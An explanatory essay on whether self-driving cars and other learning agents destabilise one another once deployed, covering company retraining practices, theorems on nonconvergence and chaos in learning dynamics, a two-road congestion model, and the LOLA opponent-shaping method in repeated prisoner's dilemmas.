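# Self-driving cars and other learning agents: how they affect one another once deployed, and how that can be understood

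## The concern, and how self-driving cars learn today

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a person's help. Engineers build much of that software with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to recorded driving or practice in simulation instead of following a hand-written rule for every situation. Researchers use the term learning agent for any system that chooses actions and changes how it chooses them based on the results. Trading programs and recommendation systems can be learning agents, and people are too. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of what happens when several learning agents share an environment. It borrows heavily from game theory, the older mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have made the subject practical because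 they share public roads with human drivers and with one another.

One concern in this field is about cars that keep learning once they are in traffic. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) raised it in the ethics statement of *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, a technical paper about steering what another agent learns. They wrote that, assuming learning agents will enter the real world, "it is important we understand how such agents interact", and gave "online learning self-driving cars" as their example. The remark is short and conditional, and the paper's experiments use small games and grid worlds, not cars.

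Jakob Foerster, the paper's last author, had made the case at greater length six years earlier in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He counted self-driving cars among the problems that involve many learners at once, and warned that sensible-looking rules can have "drastic, unintended outcomes" when algorithms ignore one another's presence. His two examples were second-hand books whose prices exploded on Amazon and the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Both come from markets, and programs that follow fixed rules can produce such effects without learning, so part of the worry is about interaction itself, and learning is a further complication. Foerster also made a much stronger prediction, that a failure to develop learning algorithms from which reciprocity emerges "would lead to disastrous outcomes",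 which he supported with results from simple games. He made a more modest claim about traffic itself, that each driver wants to arrive soon and nobody is trying to make the traffic as a whole efficient.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this.

1. Self-driving cars go on learning after their makers deploy them. This is an empirical claim about engineering practice, and one can check it against what the companies do.
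2. Each car is part of the other cars' environment, so when one car learns, the others face a changed environment, and if they learn in response, it changes again for the first. Foerster's word for such an environment is nonstationary. Given that the cars learn and that they meet, this much is logic. How big the changes are, and whether they die down, is empirical.
3. A test of one car in traffic that does not learn cannot show effects that arise only when several agents learn together. That is close to true by definition. Whether the hidden effects are large enough and bad enough to matter is again empirical.
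4. Therefore nobody can call the deployment safe without understanding the interaction. This is a judgement about what safety requires. It fails if some other guarantee, such as a hard limit on how a car may move, holds no matter what the other cars learn.

Khan and colleagues claim only that understanding is important. The conclusion about safety is a stronger claim that depends on all four steps.

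Nonstationarity can do harm even when agents share a goal. Foerster describes an agent that picks the best available action while a teammate is trying something odd. The result is poor, so the agent wrongly learns to avoid that action. A self-driving car could similarly merge correctly in front of a car that is experimenting with its braking, and wrongly learn to avoid such merges.

### Policies, equilibria and naive learners

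A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. For a car, the observations are camera images and other sensor readings, and the actions are movements of the steering, brakes and throttle. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. J₁ denotes the total that agent 1 can expect. It depends on every other agent's policy as well as agent 1's own, which causes most of the difficulty. Learning in operation, which Khan and colleagues call online learning, means changing the policy while the system is in use.

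Some games are zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is another's loss, and in fully cooperative games all agents receive the same reward. A general-sum game lies between these: the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Traffic is a general-sum game, since nobody wants a crash and nearly everybody would like to go first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, if π\* is the set of policies, then for every agent a and every alternative policy πₐ,

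Jₐ(πₐ\*, π₋ₐ\*) ≥ Jₐ(πₐ, π₋ₐ\*),

where π₋ₐ\* stands for the policies of all the other agents. Nothing in this definition makes an equilibrium good for anyone. Khan and colleagues point out that in general-sum games many equilibria coincide with the worst outcomes for the group, which is why training methods that do well in poker or in team games do not carry over.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, and Foerster's version has these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

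| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (−1, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| Agent 1 defects | (0, −3) | (−2, −2) |

Agent 1 gains one point by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if agent 2 cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if agent 2 defects. The same holds for agent 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, although both agents would be better off cooperating, which gives each of them −1 instead of −2.

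A naive learner is an agent that improves its own result while treating the other agents as fixed. If θ₁ stands for the numbers that specify agent 1's policy (in a neural network, its weights), each learning step is

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ · ∇J₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where δ is the size of the step and ∇J₁ is the direction in θ₁ along which J₁ rises fastest while θ₂ stays put. In the one-round dilemma it is easy to work out where this leads. Let p be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and q the probability that agent 2 does. Multiplying out the table gives

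J₁ = −2 − p + 2q.

Agent 1's cooperation lowers J₁ at a rate of one, whatever q is, so a naive learner keeps reducing p. Agent 2 reduces q for the same reason, and they end at −2 each. The 2q term has the larger coefficient, but it depends on agent 2's policy, and a naive learner doesn't account for how its own behaviour might change that policy.

Repeating the game makes cooperation more feasible, because an agent can respond to a defection in a later round. Two agents that play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, average −1 each, and this too can be an equilibrium. Yet the pairs of naive learners that Khan and colleagues trained on a repeated version still finished at −2.0 each. However, Foerster notes that naive learning works surprisingly well in many settings where the agents share a goal.

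A similar case can arise in traffic when two cars meet where a ramp joins a motorway. Each can ease off or press on. In this example, each car loses one second if both ease off, and two seconds if both press on and have to brake hard. If only one presses on, it loses no time and the other loses three seconds. These numbers make the merge a prisoner's dilemma, and naive learners will learn to press on.

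The numbers are chosen to fit, though. If both cars press on and collide, that is the worst outcome for each, and the game becomes what game theorists call chicken, in which one car giving way to the other is an equilibrium. Which game a real merge resembles depends on speeds, gaps and what the designers chose to reward. Cooperation in driving also takes a sequence of actions, as Khan and colleagues stress, and often one cannot tell from any single action whether a car is cooperating.

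### What the companies say they do

Robotaxi companies do not describe a car that rewrites its own policy as it drives. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives the fullest account of how its cars learn. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* distinguishes an inner learning loop from an outer one.

The inner loop runs in simulation, with no real passengers or pedestrians involved. Waymo's driving software, which the company calls the Driver, practises there through ordinary reinforcement learning, receiving rewards or penalties for what it does. A second model, the Critic, grades the driving.

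The outer loop begins with records of driverless trips, in which the Critic flags driving that should have been better. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The retrained Driver goes back into the simulator, where the Critic checks that the fixes work. The new version goes out to the cars only after Waymo's safety process has confirmed the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's later *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence and adds feedback from riders and communities as a source of things to fix.

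Waymo trains models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those in its cars. On this description, learning happens in the data centre rather than in the car. Separate software in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

In the thesis that helped to raise the concern about learning cars, Foerster already assumed that they would learn in instalments. A passage on learning from batches of past experience gives autonomous cars as an example, with fleet data used to "periodically train and dispatch new policies".

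Tesla's practice looks broadly similar, with some small exceptions. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads the company's AI work, has said that its customers' cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which Tesla's software picks the most useful samples for training, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company. Tesla does the selection and training centrally, then releases new behaviour in numbered versions. The exceptions are in the version that reached early users in November 2026. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for a particular speed camera, the car remembers the preference. The car also uses its owner's parking history to choose where to park, and its navigation learns from the routes that other Teslas take, for now only at the start and end of a trip.

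A remembered override is technically learning in operation, because the car's behaviour changes in response to feedback during use. But it is a very small case, more like a saved setting than a new way of driving. Shared routes are more interesting because the choices of some cars shape the later choices of others, though they affect where a car goes and have little to do with how it behaves at a merge.

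The Chinese operator Pony.ai uses the boldest language, calling its training system, PonyWorld 2.0, self-improving. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) recounts that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the company's head of AI research, Bo Xiao, described software that can find gaps in its own abilities and generate training scenarios to fill them. One recorded encounter at an intersection can become hundreds or thousands of variations. People still collect data and retrain the software. If it does badly at certain junctions in low afternoon sun, it issues a request, a team drives out to collect examples, and the engineers upload them and retrain it. In *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving*, chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou spoke of a "more self-improving approach to autonomous driving development", so the term describes the development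 process rather than the kind of car behind the original worry.

All three companies, then, rely mainly on learning between releases. They retrain on data from use and then install a new version. The first step of the argument is mostly false of today's driving policies.

### What simulated traffic leaves out

The claim about testing is better supported, in part by the companies themselves. Waymo writes that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react to what its car does. In its simulations, other road users respond if the car brakes or swerves. This answers the crudest form of the objection, that developers test a car in traffic that doesn't react to it.

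A simulated motorist who brakes when a robotaxi cuts in is reacting, which is different from learning. A motorist who meets robotaxis every day for a month may learn to expect them always to give way, and a simulator fitted to last year's traffic will not include motorists who have learned this.

In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the self-driving company Pony.ai argues that a simulator must reproduce the different ways a driver may respond when another car starts to merge, such as yielding, speeding up, hesitating or holding position. It says that people respond differently to an AI driver than to a human one, and that the only way to find out how is to put AI drivers on the road. It also reports that some of its largest gains in safety came after its driverless cars were already operating at scale. If that is right, testing before deployment was bound to miss something about interaction.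 However, the post gives no measurements of how differently people respond, and Pony.ai has a commercial interest in the claim, since the post also argues that competitors without large fleets can never catch up. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) also reported doubts about simulation, noting that not all experts are convinced that AI-generated training data mirrors reality.

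### Three speeds of learning

It helps to separate three kinds of change that the phrase "learning cars" runs together.

Learning in operation is the fastest kind. A car could in principle change its policy within a single trip, and no engineer would see the new policy before other road users did. Khan and colleagues had this kind of learning in mind, and the companies say it is limited to details such as the speed cameras.

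Learning between releases is slower and includes a check before each release. The learner is also the company rather than the individual car, because all cars running the same release share one policy. A city with three robotaxi services therefore has three learners. That is far fewer than if each car learned independently, but each learner changes the behaviour of many cars at once.

People and rival firms adapt on their own schedules, which a company releasing new driving software can't control. Nobody reviews motorists' new habits for safety. Rival firms do test, but each tests its own cars, and each retrains on data recorded on roads where the others' cars were driving.

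This last fact means that a company can also act as a naive learner, but more slowly. When it retrains on the past few months' records, it improves its own policy while treating everyone else's behaviour in those records as fixed, just as the update rule above treats θ₂. Suppose that one company's new release yields more readily at merges. A second company then records more cars yielding, and its next release learns from those records to press on. The first company in turn records more aggressive driving around its cars and retrains on it. The example is hypothetical, and a company might well notice the drift and correct for it. But every release could pass its own maker's tests, because each company would be testing against the traffic it had last recorded.

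## What mathematics proves about agents that learn together

The drift between two retraining companies was hypothetical, but mathematicians have proved that something similar happens in games small enough to work through on paper. They have also proved that it stops under some conditions.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a penny if the sides match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. The game is zero-sum, and in its only Nash equilibrium both players show heads half the time. Let u be player 1's lean towards heads, meaning the probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let v be player 2's. Player 1 then expects to win uv pennies a round, and player 2 expects −uv. If both are naive learners and both update at the same moment with step δ, then

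new u = u + δv,

new v = v − δu.

Squaring the two lines and adding them gives

(new u)² + (new v)² = (1 + δ²)(u² + v²),

because the cross terms cancel. The left side is the squared distance from equilibrium after the step, so the distance grows at every step, however small δ is. With δ = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times what it was, and the distance itself is about 1.6 times what it was.

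Suppose player 1 starts at 55% heads and player 2 at 50%. Player 2 leans towards tails to avoid a match, player 1 follows, player 2 swings back towards heads, and so on. In 100 steps they circle the equilibrium about one and a half times, and the widest swing grows from 55% to about 58%. Each update improves a player's result against the other's current policy, but the other player is already changing that policy.

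The timing of the updates matters a lot. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), a paper about neural networks that train against each other, proves the growth described above and shows that it stops if the players take turns. Their policies then circle the equilibrium at a bounded distance without reaching it, while the average of their policies approaches it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that, for a wider class of zero-sum games, the error of the average after T steps is of order 1/T, provided that the equilibrium gives every action some probability. Rival car companies neither update at the same moment nor take turns, so neither result carries over directly.

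### Regret, and what averages leave out

Players who never settle may still do well on average, and much of the theory of learning in games is about averages. Its main measure is regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total cost it paid, minus what it would have paid by using the best single action in every round while everyone else did exactly what they did:

regret = Σₜ cₜ(the agent's choice in round t) − minₛ Σₜ cₜ(s),

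where cₜ(s) is the cost of action s in round t. Take a commuter who spent 3,000 minutes on 100 trips and would have spent 2,900 by always using the ring road. The regret is 100 minutes, or one minute a day. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other agents do. Several simple ones exist.

Suppose every agent runs such an algorithm, and one of the T rounds is picked at random. The agents' actions in that round follow a joint probability distribution. Under this distribution, an agent's expected cost is its average cost over the T rounds. If it switched to a fixed action s, its expected cost would be the average cost of s over the same rounds. The agent's regret per round is the gap between its own average cost and that of the best fixed action. So when every agent's regret per round is near zero, no agent could gain noticeably by committing in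 advance to a single action. Game theorists call a joint distribution with this property a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but so are many other distributions, because the agents' choices may be correlated.

The argument depends only on averages, so the order of the rounds doesn't matter, and behaviour on any given day can be odd. Suppose two cars commute between the same towns by two roads, each with a fast lane and a slow lane. A trip takes 20 minutes in the fast lane and 21 in the slow one, plus 10 minutes if the other car is on the same road. The cars always take different roads, swap roads every morning, and always use the slow lane. Both average 21 minutes. A car that always took the fast lane of one road would share that road with the other car every second day and average 25 minutes. So neither car has any regret, and their record is a coarse correlated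 equilibrium, even though every day both choose a lane that is a minute slower no matter what the other does.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that no-regret algorithms can converge at the best possible rate while every agent, in every round, takes an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The proof applies to congestion games, the standard models in which a road or other resource becomes worse to use as more agents use it. The paper designs the algorithms to produce this behavior, so the result shows that low regret doesn't rule out bad choices, but ordinary learners needn't behave this way.

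A stricter measure, swap regret, also compares an agent's record with rules such as "whenever you took the slow lane, take the fast lane beside it". The two commuters would do badly by this measure. But Piliouras and colleagues also give a game with six agents, each with two actions, in which swap regret vanishes at the best possible rate while play is chaotic. The chaos depends on perfectly matched starting points. When they added tiny mismatches in simulation, play left the chaotic pattern for one of several repeating cycles, depending on the mismatch.

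Forecasting has an even more basic limit. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) proves that for some games no general procedure can determine whether play will ever reach a given state, even though the learning rule is simple, deterministic and fully known.

### The impossibility theorems

Perhaps a better learning rule would settle at a Nash equilibrium in every game. Two theorems rule this out, under different assumptions.

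Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to reach the Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Under an uncoupled rule, a player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategy and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural condition for rival car companies, since one company can watch how another's cars drive but can't see the reward that shapes their driving. The proof assumes that the rule is smooth and deterministic, that it uses no memory beyond the current strategies, and that a successful rule returns play to the equilibrium after any small disturbance. It does not assume that the players are rational, or even that they try to do better.

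One proof uses a game with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can produce a game whose equilibrium has player 1 choosing the first action 51% of the time and the others still at 50%. A learning rule that leads players to equilibrium must keep player 1 there. But player 1's adjustments can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also keep player 1 at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%. The same reasoning applies to 52% or 49%.

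So when only player 1 has strayed from the equilibrium, player 1's own rule does not bring it back, and the same is true of the other two players. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix of derivatives that describes motion near the equilibrium. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero. The equilibrium cannot be stable, because stability would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which would make the sum negative.

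Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the uncoupled condition and let the rule use everyone's payoffs. They kept three other requirements:

- The rule is deterministic and continuous.
- Play that has reached a Nash equilibrium stays there.
- Some measure of distance left to go, known as a Lyapunov function, falls all the time until play reaches equilibrium, and is constant across any connected set of equilibria.

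They then gave a two-player game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors, for which no rule meets all three. Its equilibria form a closed loop, and the space of all possible strategies has no hole. A rule that met all three would have to draw the whole space continuously onto the loop while keeping the loop still, which is impossible for the same reason that a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

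Hardly any games have a loop of equilibria, which is an obvious objection to the result. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and for those games Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to pick an equilibrium and head straight for it. But someone has to compute the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this in general. The group's earlier *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) also has a version of the result for approximate equilibria, which covers a family of games too large to dismiss as coincidences. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, it holds for approximations as loose as about 0.09. However, it makes the strong assumption that play must come to rest at every approximate equilibrium.

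Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, confirmed that the 2023 theorem needs both its unusual game and its strong definition of convergence. They conjecture that the obstacle in ordinary games is computation, meaning that any learning rule that always converges must have at least one step that is intractable to compute. They proved this for two families of rules under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, and gave reasons why a general proof may be hard to find.

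In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) studied local equilibria, where neither player can make a small change that improves its payoff to a first approximation. Gradient methods usually aim for these equilibria. In the paper's example, two players each pick three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are quadratic and zero-sum. No continuous, deterministic method that rests at every local equilibrium of this game can make the whole set of them stably attract play from every starting point. This result covers the usual gradient, optimistic and momentum methods, and it still holds if the payoffs change slightly. It doesn't apply to methods that head for one selected equilibrium.

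Learning rules can get around all these theorems by using randomness. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) presents an uncoupled rule with a random element that converges to approximate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues point out that even jumping to random strategies will eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although it takes exponentially long.

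The theorems rule out only a guarantee that learning will reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. A learning rule that fails in some contrived game can still work well at a motorway junction. Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium is also not bad in itself, because some equilibria are poor outcomes. To find out whether learning that never settles does any harm, one has to add up the losses in a particular game.

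### Two roads

Suppose N cars travel between the same two places every morning. A share x of them takes road 1 and the rest take road 2. A trip costs aNx on road 1 and bN(1 − x) on road 2, so each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. At equilibrium the two costs are equal, which happens at

x\* = b/(a + b).

This split also gives the lowest total cost, so there is no conflict here between what suits each driver and what suits everyone.

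The cars learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method in machine learning. Each car has a probability of taking each road. After every trip it multiplies each probability by exp(−ε × that road's latest cost), where ε is the step, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. With many identical cars, the share x moves just as the probability does. Dividing road 1's new share by road 2's removes the rescaling:

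new x/(1 − new x) = x/(1 − x) · exp[−εN(a + b)(x − x\*)].

Now suppose the share is slightly off, at x\* + d. Near the equilibrium, a change of d in the share changes the logarithm of x/(1 − x) by about d/[x\*(1 − x\*)]. Taking logarithms of both sides and multiplying through by x\*(1 − x\*) gives

new d = (1 − k)d, where k = εN(a + b)x\*(1 − x\*).

The deviation shrinks only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1. Since k is positive, the equilibrium is stable when k is below 2 and unstable when k is above 2. When k is between 1 and 2, the cars overshoot each morning, but by less each time. When k is above 2, so many cars leave the busy road at once that the other road ends up further above its equilibrium traffic than the first one was.

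With a = b = 0.5 the equilibrium is 50:50 and k is εN/4, so the threshold is εN = 8. Starting from a 60:40 split, the share on road 1 goes like this:

| Morning | εN = 4 | εN = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |

In the right-hand column, each road's share of the traffic keeps swinging between about 7% and 93%. Each road still carries half the cars on average, but nearly everyone is on the crowded road nearly every morning, so the average trip takes 74% longer than at equilibrium. A single driver who took the same road every day would spend 42% less time travelling than the learners do. So the learners' regret is large and does not shrink, because multiplicative weights with a fixed step is not a no-regret algorithm at this level of traffic.

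Whether traffic oscillates violently depends on the step multiplied by the number of cars. Examining a single car cannot reveal the problem, because the same car and software are harmless on a quiet road network but contribute to the oscillation on a busy one.

A small extension of the model shows how separate tests can miss this instability. Two companies each run half the cars, and εN = 9.6, so k is 2.4. The first company tests its learning software while the second company's cars stay at a fixed 50:50 split. Only half of the traffic responds to a disturbance, so the effective k is 1.2, and any deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size each morning. The second company runs the same test and gets the same result. When both companies switch learning on, all the traffic responds, 1 − k is −1.4, and a small deviation grows by 40% a morning until the split swings between about 17% and 83%.

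This applies directly to the step in the safety argument about testing one car in traffic that does not learn, because here the combination fails even though both tests were run honestly and gave accurate results.

### Chaos and average cost

In *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues built on *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017), which had found cycles and chaos with two agents and two roads. They proved that with two identical roads, every mixed starting split settles at 50:50 up to the threshold. Above it, all but a countable set of starting points end in a two-day swing like the one in the table. As traffic grows, the swing approaches the extreme in which everybody takes one road one day and the other road the next, and the average travel time approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible.

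If the roads differ, so that the equilibrium is not 50:50, enough traffic always produces chaos. With an equilibrium of 70:30, for instance, the split between the roads settles when traffic is light. As traffic increases, it alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually never repeats. The proof shows that a three-day cycle exists, and a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke shows that any one-dimensional system of this kind with a three-step cycle is chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues illustrate the chaos by labelling each day as roughly balanced, too heavy on road 1 or too heavy on road 2. The number of different label sequences that can occur grows exponentially with the number of days.

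In all of these cases, including the chaotic ones, the long-run average share on road 1 is exactly the equilibrium share. A planner who looked only at averages over a long period would see a system in perfect balance. The cost depends on the variance instead:

average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + variance of x / [x\*(1 − x\*)].

For the swing between 7% and 93%, the variance is about 0.184 and x\*(1 − x\*) is 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives the 74% above. Economists often judge a road network by its price of anarchy, which is the cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For these two roads that ratio is exactly 1, the best possible value, but it doesn't reflect the swing because it measures only equilibria, and the traffic is never at equilibrium.

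Regret does vanish if learners take smaller steps as they gain experience, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that this can take far too long. The standard bound on regret scales with the longest possible travel time, which in New York would be the time spent in the jam if every driver took the same road. They suggest that regret could therefore take hundreds of years to become negligible. That figure comes from a worst-case bound, and the two-road model can give a much shorter time. If the roads are identical, a trip at equilibrium takes 25 minutes and the step on day n is 1/√n, then k falls below 2 after about 156 days, provided that traffic volume stays the same. Chotibut and colleagues also prove that if traffic grows roughly in proportion to √n, the system can remain chaotic forever.

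Later work has mostly shown that the result holds more widely. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that chaos can arise in large populations of varied learners whose interests are strongly aligned, and that it then leaves every individual worse off. Piliouras and colleagues studied two identical roads whose travel times rise with the p-th power of traffic instead of in proportion to it. Past the threshold, the average travel time can approach 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times when p is 4. The effective step also rises with the p-th power of the number of cars, so doubling the traffic multiplies it by 16 when p is 4. They also found chaos under ordinary gradient steps, so it isn't specific to multiplicative weights.

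Even when traffic is chaotic, its long-run statistics might be predictable. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies the same two-road model and describes how often each possible split of traffic between the roads occurs in the long run. Where such a description exists, one could forecast how many mornings a year road 1 will be overloaded, even without knowing which mornings.

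### When learning does settle

Learning settles more reliably in some kinds of game than in others. Congestion games belong to a class called potential games, in which one function of everybody's choices goes down whenever any single agent changes its choice to its own benefit. For the two roads, this function is proportional to ax² + b(1 − x)², which is lowest at x\*. Learners that take small enough steps reach x\* and stay there, and the swings above happen when larger steps overshoot it. Two-player zero-sum games also have reliable learning methods. These include optimistic methods, which use the last two rounds of play and settle in matching pennies, where the simultaneous steps do not.

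So for any fixed amount of traffic there is a safe step. The best one in the two-road model is k = 1, which explains why the 60:40 start with εN = 4 is almost perfectly balanced by the second morning. Piliouras and colleagues doubt that this is very useful in practice, because drivers would need to know the total traffic and the shape of the cost curve, and selfish drivers have no reason to coordinate their learning rates. These are good reasons to doubt that drivers could hit the ideal step, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could stay below the threshold, since a cautious upper estimate of traffic would be enough for that. The drawback of a cautious step is that the cars respond slowly when a road really does close.

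Staggering the updates helps too. If only a random quarter of the cars reconsider their route each morning, the effective k falls to a quarter, by the same calculation as for the two companies. Forgetting may also help. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that chaos persists when learners have different or self-adjusting step sizes, but that gradually discounting old experience can prevent it under certain conditions.

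In general, learning seems less likely to converge when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. Payoffs in traffic are far from random, though, because road users share an interest in avoiding crashes and jams.

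### How far the proofs reach

These results all concern small games with simple rules. In the two-road model, each car makes one decision a day and then learns the travel time on both roads, including the one it did not take. A navigation service might know both times, but a car at a merge does not find out what would have happened if it had braked. The policy that controls the merge is also a neural network with a vast number of weights, and none of the theorems gives a threshold for such a system.

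The models also leave out people who could intervene. A company that tests each release and watches its fleet might notice that 93% of the traffic is on one road and turn the learning off within days. And real updates are noisy and uneven, which can break up an oscillation.

Route choice fits these conditions best, because many vehicles respond to the same information about the same few roads. Simulated fleets that learn their routes and algorithms that learn to set prices also fit better than cars negotiating a junction. There is some evidence that the effect occurs outside pure theory. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a closely related algorithm failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice.

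The harm in the road models is delay. A swing from 7% to 93% means long queues, but the equations don't include collisions, so an oscillation in routes could delay everyone without making any single car drive less safely.

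## Experiments with learning agents in simple games

In the two-road model, cars affect one another's learning only as a side effect of choosing a road. Researchers have also built agents that steer what another agent learns, a technique they call opponent shaping. It began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The warning about online-learning cars comes from a later paper in the same line of work. "Opponent" here means any other learner, including one worth cooperating with.

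### Looking one step ahead

The 2017 method, LOLA, changes the naive learner's update in one respect. A naive learner improves J₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected result against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent improves its expected result against the policy that the other agent will have after one more learning step:

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂J₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the step size that LOLA assumes for agent 2. So Δθ₂ is simply the naive update seen from agent 2's side. For a small step,

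J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂J₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1 controls only θ₁, so it follows the gradient of this expression with respect to θ₁. Foerster and colleagues keep the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂ and ignore its effect on ∇₂J₁, which leaves

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ∇₁J₁ + δη(∇₂J₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂J₂.

Without the last term, this is the naive update. In that term, ∇₂J₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂J₂ measures how much a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1.

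In the one-round prisoner's dilemma the last term is zero, because agent 2's gain from defecting doesn't depend on agent 1. Repetition changes this, as a simplified version of the repeated game shows. Suppose that agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, while agent 1 reacts to agent 2's last move. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a after a defection and a + r after a cooperation, so r measures how strongly it reciprocates. Over a long game, agent 1 cooperates in a share a + rq of the rounds, and the earlier payoffs become

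J₁ = −2 − a + (2 − r)q,

J₂ = −2 + 2a + (2r − 1)q.

Agent 2 gains by cooperating once r is above ½. A naive agent 1 never gets there. With q held fixed, J₁ falls as r rises, because reciprocating means cooperating more often and cooperation is costly. LOLA's update for r is

new r = r + δ[−q + 2η(2 − r)].

The −q comes from the naive update. The other part is positive because more reciprocity leads agent 2 to learn to cooperate, which benefits agent 1. Starting from r = 0 and q = ½, r rises if η is above 1/8. The update for a has no shaping part, because a doesn't affect whether agent 2 gains by cooperating, so a falls. Agent 1 ends up cooperating only in reply to cooperation, which is close to tit-for-tat.

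Foerster and colleagues ran the full repeated game 50 times with each kind of agent. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the score for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and followed tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled play, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17. LOLA agents also settled near the equilibrium in matching pennies, where naive learners updating simultaneously spiral away from it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main result, with averages of −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

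An agent also gains if it alone switches to LOLA. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners do against each other.

### Two agents that each expect the other to adapt

LOLA has three weaknesses. It requires access to the other agent's payoffs and policy parameters, accounts for only one future learning step, and models the other agent as a naive learner.

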